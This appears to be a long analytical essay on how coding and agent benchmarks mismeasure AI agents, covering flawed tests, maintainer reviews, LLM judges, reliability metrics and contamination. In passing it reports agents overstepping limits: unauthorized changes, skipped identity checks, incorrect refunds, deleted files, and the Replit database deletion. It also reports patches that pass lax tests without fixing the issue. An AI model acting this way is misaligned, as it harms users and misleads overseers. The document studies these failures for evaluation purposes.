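The tests come from the projects' developers. A developer who fixes a bug usually adds a few tests to show that the fix works, and has no reason to cover mistakes someone else might make in a different fix. As Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-ABS*, the benchmark uses these tests for the harder job of separating every correct patch from every incorrect one.

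A checker can make two kinds of error. It can accept bad work, which raises an agent's score, or reject good work, which lowers it. These errors can cancel out, so a plausible score doesn't show that the tests are sound.

### Wrong patches that pass

One SWE-bench task concerns the Django code that opens the command-line program for PostgreSQL, a database. The task is to make Django pass the password to that program in an environment variable, which can hold only text. The human fix first converts the password to text, in case it is a number. The project's tests use only the password "secret". Yu and colleagues found 25 agent patches that left out the conversion and passed these tests, although they fail on a numeric password.

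To find more such cases, they had a language model write tests for code that the existing tests never ran, surrounding each human fix. The model also wrote deliberately flawed patches that passed every test so far, then wrote more tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified that had previously passed, or about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

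Yu and colleagues built the new tests from the human fix, so a patch can fail for differing from that fix in a way the issue never mentions. Calling all the rejected patches incorrect, as they do, is therefore too strong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) rechecked 60 Django patches that the new tests had rejected. For eight, the failing test was broken or depended on an unspecified detail, such as the name of a helper function. A language model judged the other 52 and found that the issue clearly required the tested behavior in only 6 cases and didn't require it in 32, with 14 unclear.

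One in five therefore probably overestimates the share of passing patches that ignore part of the request. But people leave things out of requests, and a Django user with a numeric password would hit the error whether or not the issue mentioned it.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified looked for the opposite error, tests that reject correct solutions. It covered 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks turned out to have serious faults. In 35.5% of all 138, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the task description left out.

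One of the faulty tasks comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. In the task description, the only problem is that a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic misses one root. The original developer fixed three separate issues in that function at once, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, so it was bound to find tests that reject good work and to miss lax tests, which let bad work pass. Yu and colleagues started from passing patches and found mostly lax tests. Because the two audits chose their samples by whether solutions failed or passed, neither shows which error is more common.

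The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a 2025 set of guidelines for benchmark builders, had already criticized SWE-bench Verified for insufficient tests and τ-bench for counting empty responses as successes.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, 731 of them public. The top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

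An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In the first review, agents built on Codex examined each task several times, running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the cases where the agents assigned a defect to a category.

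OpenAI sorts the defects into four types, which don't all push scores the same way.

| Defect | What goes wrong | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details that the task doesn't specify | Lowers them |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check a requirement that an agent couldn't reasonably infer | Lowers them |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests skip part of the requested feature | Raises them |
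| Misleading prompt | The task description points to behavior that the tests reject | Lowers them |

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post published the day after OpenAI's February recommendation, had already reported such defects in a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks. One task is to change NodeBB, a forum program, so that people can register with an invitation and no email address. Both of its tests supply an email address, so they pass even if registration without one doesn't work. In another task, from the Flipt project, the operator "is not one of" had behaved exactly like "is one of". The project later fixed this, but the benchmark still uses the tests from before the fix, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

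Lax tests were among that audit's most common findings. They were less prominent in OpenAI's, where engineers picked low coverage as the main defect in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents picked it in 4.1%. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and nobody examined the 445 tasks it didn't flag any further. Some of those probably have lax tests too, which would put the true share of broken tasks above 30%.

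### An 80% score when 30% of tasks are broken

The score on the sound tasks depends on how many broken ones the agent passed. Let x be the pass rate on the sound tasks and y the pass rate on the broken ones. Then:

**0.70x + 0.30y = 0.803**

The published 80.3% is compatible with a pass rate of anywhere from about 72% to 100% on the sound tasks. The rate would be 72% if the agent passed every broken task. Even if it passed every sound task, about 34% of the broken ones must also have counted as passes to reach 80.3%, and a lower rate on the sound tasks would require more.

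Lax tests can't explain all of those passes. The engineers counted 34.1% of tasks as broken. Low test coverage is the main defect in 9.4% of all tasks, and the other 24.7% have defects that mostly cause good work to fail. If agents failed every task in that second group, the highest possible score would be about 75%, but the top score is already above that. Agents can sometimes pass a strict test because it requires only a function name that many programmers would choose anyway. In other cases, the solution may have been in the model's training data. Points near the top of the scale are therefore poor evidence of skill at the task as described.

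The rise from 23.3%, however, is too large for the broken tasks to explain. Even if the earlier model had passed none of them and the later model had passed them all, the pass rate on sound tasks would still have risen from 33% to 72%. With this many broken tasks, large gains are still evidence of improvement, but a lead of two or three points between models is close to meaningless.

### What maintainers accept

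Maintainers of open-source projects decide which changes to merge into the main version of the code, and they may reject a patch even if it passes sound tests. For a study published in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

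METR mixed in 47 reference solutions, the human fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers knew people had written some of the patches but not which ones. They reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR told them to overlook missing tests and had removed leftover debugging files, both of which favored the agents. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks on such old code, so METR told them the patches had passed a test-based checker.

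The maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference solutions. They hadn't found most of the others bad, since they rated about 85% of the reference solutions as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR concluded that personal judgment affects the last stage of a review, and divided each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human work:

**Adjusted acceptance = acceptance ÷ 0.68**

Suppose the checker passes 70% of a model's patches and maintainers accept 34%, a gap of 36 points. Maintainers accept 68% of the reference solutions, so the model's adjusted acceptance rate is 0.34 ÷ 0.68 = 50%. The checker passes every reference solution, so its rate needs no adjustment, and the gap falls to 20 points. Across the five models METR tested, the average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly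 half of the patches that passed the tests.

The unadjusted figures are better for estimating how much agent work will pass a team's first review, because the team's reviewers will be just as fussy. The adjusted figures are better for comparing agents' work with human work, but METR's error bars understate their uncertainty because METR treated the 68% as exact. With only 47 reference solutions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 54% to 80%. Some maintainers may also have recognized fixes that their own projects had merged, which would have raised the rate.

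METR counted any patch that failed the checker as one that maintainers would reject. To test this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. They found that the checker had rejected valid work for only one issue. A sample of 27 can't rule out a rate of almost one in five, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding of faults in at least 16% of the tasks. If the checker rejected more good patches than METR assumed, the real gap is somewhat smaller.

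The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. The earlier invented example of an agent with an 80% pass rate assumed that reviewers accept 85% of the work that passes, which looks too high for these models.

### Why maintainers turned patches down

Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some didn't solve the reported problem, despite passing the tests.

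Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to fix the issue, so part of the gain in benchmark score was spurious. Claude Opus 4 was accepted only slightly more often than 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models.

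How much quality matters depends on who will maintain the code. One commenter in a discussion titled *Are LLMs not getting better?* automatically merges every AI patch in a one-person project and fixes problems later, but doubts that a large professional project would accept most of those patches. For that commenter, the automated checker's score may be a better guide than human acceptance.

METR also tested whether the gap was growing, but the results were inconclusive. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the checker's pass rate (standard error 5.5), a difference that is not significant at the 5% level. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, the difference was reversed.

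METR also converted the results into time horizons, its usual measure of task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when the automated checker judged its work and 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both figures involve some extrapolation because few SWE-bench tasks are very short or very long, but METR is confident that the checker-based figure is much too high.

METR does not claim that agents cannot write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. The agents all ran in one harness, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. An agent might need only a minute to address a reviewer's comment about naming conventions, so a rejected patch can still save a team time.

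The models in METR's sample are also old by now. A commenter in the same online discussion objects that the sample stops just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which the commenter considers a noticeable jump in quality. METR does not seem to have repeated the study with 2026 models.

### Rubrics written by maintainers

The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes using much more human judgment at the start so that later grading can run without people. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote a rubric for each task, listing the criteria a good patch should meet. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet for a maintainer to merge it. A patch that fails any blocker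 scores zero, and other patches get a weighted score.

One task from a C++ project was to write a single helper function that prints all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical, so no test of it could detect the difference. But if somebody later changes where the helper sends its text, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had classed this flaw as a blocker, meaning that a patch with it should not be merged.

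Several of the criteria address errors described above. The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail if they are meaningful. A language model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose and then runs them as usual, so that a good patch isn't rejected over a name. Other criteria limit which files a patch may touch. Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to get a deliberately wrong solution past the rubric. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes.

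Cognition has an interest in making existing benchmarks look weak, and the evidence that its rubrics are more accurate is hard to assess. Lu and colleagues first say that their benchmark accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro does, but later say that it makes 81% fewer errors than other leading benchmarks, counting both wrong solutions accepted and correct ones rejected. They don't report how often a finished rubric agrees with a maintainer who reviews the same patch. METR's results suggest that even two maintainers would often disagree about a patch.

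Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has broader tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. An accepted patch can earn less than full marks, so a model's score can be lower than its acceptance rate. Opus 5.5 cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and possibly in many more. The scores can't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed, because FrontierCode's tasks are much larger than those in METR's sample, where human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. But they show that leading 2026 models still often produce patches with faults that a maintainer would consider disqualifying.

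### Language models as judges

Readability and design have to be judged by reading the code, and most benchmarks use a language model for this. The judge's instructions can lead it to penalize valid solutions, as overly strict tests do. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) includes a judge that compares each patch with the reference solution and scores it from 1 to 5. The top score goes to patches that are "functionally equivalent to the reference", so a good patch may lose points for behaving differently in a case the task doesn't specify.

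Few studies have measured how often automated checkers agree with people, and agreement varies with the task. People mostly agreed with ShellBench's model judge, but it mostly judged whether answers contained certain facts, which is easier than deciding whether a patch is correct.

Shen and colleagues tested three Claude models on that harder question, using 90 Django patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The models could read the code, run commands and write their own tests, but could not see the human fix or the scoring tests. After the relabeling described above, 55 patches counted as wrong and 35 as correct.

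| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 | 25 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 of 55 | 27 of 55 | 3 of 35 | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 of 55 | 28 of 55 | 4 of 35 | $0.008 |

More effort helped, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Such a reviewer still has some value. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, as the stronger tests indicate for Django, then 83% are correct without review, compared with 91% of those that Opus 5.5 accepts at medium effort.

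The labels come from tests and written rules, not from maintainers. The dispute over what the issues require also affects these results, because some of the patches labeled wrong that the reviewers accepted may deserve acceptance. Without the 32 patches that failed a test the issue may not require them to pass, only 23 patches labeled wrong remain, too few to show that high effort is better than low effort for any of the models. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose product has an AI reviewer check every code submission, although their findings are not favorable to such reviewers.

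Giving a model reviewer more to read isn't enough to make it accurate. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, gave model reviewers organized but unchecked evidence about patches by GPT-5.4. The reviewers caught more defects but also rejected more good work, so they had mainly become stricter. When given the official test results, five of six reviewers caught more defects and rejected less good work, and two classified all 122 held-out cases correctly. But the correct labels also came from running tests, so those reviewers had nearly been given the answer, which can't happen in deployment because there are no official tests to run.

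A judge's objection is more useful if somebody can check it. *SWE-Proof* (2026) has a model attack a patch that has already passed the tests. The model must produce an input on which the patch violates a formal statement of the correct behavior. This method doesn't work for complaints about style, and someone has to write the formal statement first.

Another approach uses models to decide which patches people should review. In *SecProbe* (2026), two model judges rated 353 security patches from 0 to 100, and a security expert reviewed any patch whose ratings differed by more than 20 points. Experts judged 29 of these 41 patches incomplete. They also found 8 incomplete repairs among 100 patches that had passed the tests. The method saves a great deal of expert time, but if both judges miss the same flaw, they agree and the patch never reaches an expert.

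### Errors in human acceptance

Human reviewers also accept bad work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Of 30 changes that maintainers merged, 9 brought no significant gain or made the main workload slower. Nearly half of the 30 changed the program's behavior on inputs that their tests never reached. Most of the tests merged with these changes also passed on the old code, so passing them was not evidence of an improvement.

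A maintainer can tell from reading a patch that it ignores the project's conventions, but can't reliably tell that it will make the program faster. Timing the program before and after the change gives better evidence of a speedup than the maintainer's approval, and *Merged, Not Measured* recommends giving maintainers a measurement they can repeat.

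## Repeated runs and the cost of rare failures

Even when a checker judges every attempt correctly, one attempt per task can't show whether the agent would pass the same task again. A company that uses an agent to handle refunds needs to know this, because many customers will make the same request. Rabanser and colleagues describe an imaginary airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests and denies it on the other two. A benchmark that ran the request once would record a pass or a fail and miss the inconsistency, which the airline would then learn about from the customers it had turned down.

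Severity matters too, since an operator would rather have an agent that often fails harmlessly than one that rarely fails but deletes accounts when it does.

### The chance of succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of repeatability, pass^k ("pass hat k"), along with τ-bench. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. Programmers already used a similarly named measure, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits work where a test can pick out the one good answer, but in customer service every attempt affects somebody, so pass^k is more suitable.

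To estimate it, a researcher runs each task n times and counts the successes, c:

**pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)**

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in 4 of 5 runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the observed success rate of 80% would give 0.64. Squaring overestimates the true value on average, because a lucky result raises the square by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

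Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how reliably they solve individual tasks. Suppose agent A solves the same half of the tasks every time and each of the others 60% of the time, while agent B solves each task 80% of the time. Both agents average 80%.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass^2 | 68% | 64% |
| pass^4 | 56% | 41% |
| pass^8 | 51% | 17% |
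| pass@2 | 92% | 96% |

For Agent A, pass^8 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6⁸, or about 51%. For Agent B it is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. An operator who can identify the tasks that Agent A always solves can give it those tasks and leave the rest to people. This doesn't work with Agent B, which may fail any task. But a developer who checks each result and retries after a failure should prefer Agent B, which succeeds at least once in two attempts 96% of the time.

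Gupta notes that pass^k equals the single-run success rate raised to the power k when runs are independent. This holds for a single task but not for a benchmark's average, because tasks differ in difficulty. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. GPT-4o was therefore more like Agent A, nearly always solving some tasks and rarely solving others.

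Pass^k is still an average over tasks, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out. If an update makes an agent more reliable at cancelling orders but less reliable at exchanging them, pass^k may not change. The paper therefore compares repeated runs task by task and uses statistical tests to identify where the agent improved or got worse.

Differences between repeated runs can also signal a likely error when nobody knows the right answer. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks, about ten runs for each model and task. A model was correct 90.2% of the time where it called much the same tools in the same order on each run, and 61.2% of the time where the sequence varied. Variation in the inputs it gave the tools had no clear relation to success. Easy tasks probably make agents both consistent and correct, so forcing an agent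 into a fixed sequence might not make it more accurate. An operator could still send a task to a person when the sequence of calls varies between runs.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues borrowed their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

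Consistency is the degree to which an agent repeats itself under identical conditions. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, then:

**Outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²**

A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if the runs split evenly. A task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36. Agent A would score 0.52 and Agent B 0.36 if the scores were calculated from their true success rates. An agent that fails every time scores 1, because the metric is designed to exclude accuracy. Other metrics measure whether the agent takes the same kinds of action, in the same order, at a similar cost.

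This formula replaced a faulty one in the preprint, which gave zero to any task with mixed results, so four successes in five runs scored the same as three in five. *New Paper*, the post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan that announced the work, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which uses the corrected formula and includes some newer models, the range is 55% to 87%.

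Robustness is the share of an agent's accuracy that survives a change in conditions. For injected faults such as timeouts:

**Fault robustness = the smaller of 1 and (accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy without them)**

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 76% scores 0.95, the second figure divided by the first. The researchers calculate the same ratio for changes in data formats and for reworded instructions.

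Predictability depends on whether an agent's confidence says anything about its results. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then sorted the answers into groups with similar ratings and compared each group's average confidence with its actual success rate:

**Calibration = 1 − Σ over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |success rate − average confidence|**

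Suppose an agent solves 70% of the 60 tasks on which it reports 90% confidence, and 50% of the 40 tasks on which it reports 60% confidence. Its calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.84.

An agent can be well calibrated without helping a user decide which results to check. For example, an agent that solves 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which tasks it failed. A separate metric, discrimination, is the fraction of all success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5.

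In this framework, safety means only how often an agent breaks a rule during a task and how much harm that could do.

**Safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of tasks with a violation**

GPT-4o reads the record of each run and rates any problem from 0 to 10. Low-severity violations get a weight of 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and high ones 1. Only the worst violation in a run counts, so several minor violations can't outweigh a serious one.

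### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. It left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

The protocol called for five runs of every task. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and a program made tool calls fail with 20% probability. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in each model's choice of words where possible. Some variation remained because computing hardware doesn't always round numbers in the same order. Products often leave that randomness on, so their agents may be less consistent than the ones tested.

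Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability (the average of consistency, predictability and robustness) rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways.

The tracker's results for individual models, such as Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show which parts improved. The Gemini figures come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google.

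| Model, τ-bench airline tasks | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Reworded requests | Runs with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 97% |
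| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 94% |

Calibration and compliance with rules improved greatly between Claude 3 Haiku and the 2026 models, but outcome consistency barely changed. The table's accuracy figures all match whole numbers out of 78, which suggests that each task was run three times instead of the planned five. With 78 runs, one run changes accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little.

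Gemini 3.5 Flash solved four out of five tasks, but its confidence was almost useless for identifying the ones it failed. The framework summarizes predictability with the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82, lower than the score of about 0.845 it would have received for reporting 81% confidence on every task.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the overall score. An agent that always reports its own average success rate gets a Brier score of 0.75 if it solves half its tasks and 0.95 if it solves 95%, although its reported confidence doesn't distinguish failures from successes in either case. The score rises with accuracy even though Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics so that better accuracy wouldn't automatically raise them.

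Most models scored close to 1 for fault robustness, but this may be largely because the test let few faults reach them. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the agent would see only about 2% of calls fail.

Rewording the request revealed clearer differences between the models. Several lost much more accuracy on GAIA than on τ-bench. An agent that slightly misreads a τ-bench request still has only a few valid actions to choose from, while on GAIA it may start a different web search and never return to the original question. Consistency also depends on the setting. GPT-5.5's combined consistency score was 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

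Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, ahead of unauthorized changes, skipped identity checks and giving in to customers who argued with the policy. They are still the most common on the tracker, which includes the newest models. A company that deploys an agent to handle refunds should worry more about these errors than about a few points of accuracy.

### Why safety stays out of the average

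Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because serious violations are rare and an average can hide them. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Its safety score of 0.99 would look excellent beside a consistency score of 0.84.

GPT-5.5, for example, averages 0.89 across consistency, predictability and robustness on τ-bench. Including its safety score of 0.96 would raise the average to 0.90, even though the model broke a rule in about one run in sixteen. The researchers recommend treating safety as a hard constraint and not deploying an agent that falls below the required level, however well it does on everything else.

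They also argue, in hindsight, that their metrics could have given early warning of incidents such as the deletion of Replit's database. But they didn't run Replit's agent through the tests, and a handful of runs could easily have missed the deletion.

### Will capable models be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from accuracy, despite the objection that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but argue that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and will stay that way as researchers write harder ones. Among imperfect agents, one may fail on the same tasks every time, so its developers can find and fix the causes, while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks each time.

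In their announcement, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being an issue. Such high accuracy matters because an agent that succeeds on 99% of tasks has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them without a failure. At 99.9%, the chance is 90%.

The researchers doubt that language-model agents are on track for this, though they acknowledge that a straight line through their own results would reach full reliability in about three years. They reject that projection because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They have no data on that yet and call their findings tentative.

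Some newer evidence favors the objection. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested models on finding the root causes of system failures, with three passes over every case. Moving from the weaker model, Luna, to the stronger one, Sol, raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the method. The share solved in some passes but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. The stronger model therefore solved few additional cases, but it solved cases far more reliably. With Luna running in Codex, single passes scored from 62% to 76%, a range wide enough to reverse a comparison between two methods.

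The τ-bench results also look different when one counts the tasks an agent solved every time. If the tracker's figures come from three runs per task, GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks in all three runs. Judging by the figures in Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the older model did so on three tasks at most. Outcome consistency rose only from 0.76 to 0.83 because Claude 3 Haiku received a perfect consistency score on at least 16 tasks that it failed every time. An airline would consider GPT-5.5 far more reliable. The finding that reliability has lagged behind accuracy therefore depends partly on a definition that counts consistent failure as reliability.

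But the strongest models are still inconsistent on some benchmarks. On about a quarter of ShellBench's tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed in some of its three tries and failed in others.

Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee fewer violations. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 60.3% accuracy, with no violations in 94.9% of runs. GPT-5.5 was 19 percentage points more accurate, but had no violations in 93.6% of runs. The difference is a single run, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is less safe, but the results don't suggest that its higher accuracy made it safer either.

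### When the agent with the higher pass rate is the worse choice

Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder. The other has twice permanently deleted documents and once overwrote a configuration file that engineers needed hours to rebuild. The second agent is worse despite its equal completion rate, and severe enough failures can make an agent worse even when it completes more tasks.

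Expected loss puts frequency and severity on one scale:

**Expected loss per task = Σ over types of failure of P(failure) × cost of that failure**

Suppose a company is choosing between Agent C, which handles 95% of refund requests correctly, and Agent D, which handles 90% correctly. An ordinary failure costs $5, because an employee has to handle the request instead. A severe failure, such as sending a large refund to the wrong account, costs $2,000. These numbers are invented.

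| Per 1,000 requests | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 950 | 900 |
| Ordinary failures | 45 | 99 |
| Severe failures | 5 | 1 |
| Cost of ordinary failures | $225 | $495 |
| Cost of severe failures | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss | $10,225 | $2,495 |

Agent C fails half as often but costs four times as much. The ranking depends on what a severe failure costs. Agent C causes four more severe failures per 1,000 requests but saves $270 on ordinary ones, so the two agents break even when a severe failure costs $67.50. If it costs less than that, Agent C, which has the higher pass rate, is the better choice. A phone-case shop and a bank could therefore reasonably choose different agents based on the same test results.

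A general-purpose severity scale can't settle this for them. If every failure in the example counted as a violation, with a weight of 0.25 for ordinary failures and 1 for severe ones, Agent C would total 16.25 and Agent D 25.75, so Agent C would look safer. The scale treats a severe failure as four times as bad as an ordinary one, but in this company it is 400 times as bad. Rabanser and colleagues advise deployers to build internal evaluations for their own circumstances, and the cost of each kind of failure is a good place to start.

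Human review also changes the calculation. Suppose a reviewer costs $1 per request and catches nine in ten severe failures, and each caught failure costs only $5. The total cost then falls to about $2,250 for Agent C and $1,700 for Agent D. Review saves the company almost $8,000 with Agent C but only about $800 with Agent D. This is why Rabanser and colleagues would set a lower bar for a coding assistant whose work a developer checks than for an agent that issues refunds by itself.

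The company's hardest problem is estimating how often the severe failures happen. In a test of 130 runs, five for each of 26 tasks, Agent C would have no severe failures about half the time. The company would then see its higher pass rate but no evidence of the severe failures.

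## Test tasks that appeared in training data

A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or their solutions appear in a model's training data, or when the agent can find them during the test. SWE-bench is prone to this because its tasks are bugs that open-source projects have already fixed in public. Running a contaminated test more often makes the score more precise but doesn't correct for the contamination.

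### Four sources of help

Developers train models on large amounts of public code, which may include the human fix for a benchmark task. A model may also have seen the project's code but not the fix, and so can predict, for example, where Django keeps its login code. Once a benchmark is public, its tasks can also enter later training. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that published patches and tests can end up in fine-tuning sets and prompt libraries as well as in general training data. An agent may also look up the fix during the test, on the web or in the project's version history.

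| Source of help | Effect on the benchmark score | Effect on new work |
|---|---|---|
| Solution in the training data | Raises it on tasks the model recalls | None, because a new bug has no fix to recall |
| Project in the training data, without the solution | Raises it, because the model knows the names and layout | Helps on that project, but much less on private code |
| Task used in later training | Raises it most on the same tasks | Some of the training may carry over, but probably less than the score suggests |
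| Answer found during the test | Raises it when the agent can reach the answer | Helps only if somebody has already published a fix |

A short calculation shows how much recall can add. Suppose a model remembers the solutions to a share r of the tasks and passes all of those, and passes a share p of the rest. Then:

**Measured pass rate = r + (1 − r) × p**

If a model recalls the solutions to 20% of the tasks and its true pass rate is 60%, it scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 68%. Recall adds eight points if the model would have passed 60% of the recalled tasks anyway, and less if those tasks are unusually easy.

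Recall also raises the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. If a model recalls the answers to 20% of the tasks, a true success rate of 20% becomes a score of 36%, while a true rate of 90% becomes 92%. This can change rankings, since a model with a true rate of 60% would score 68% and beat one that solves 65% of the tasks without recalling any.

### Asking for details the prompt leaves out

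One way to detect memorization is to ask a model for facts that it couldn't work out from the prompt. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the text of an issue and the name of its project. They then asked which file needed to change, without showing the models any code or a list of files.

| Source of the issues | OpenAI's o3 | Average of the ten models |
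|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 64% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same 12 projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 50% |

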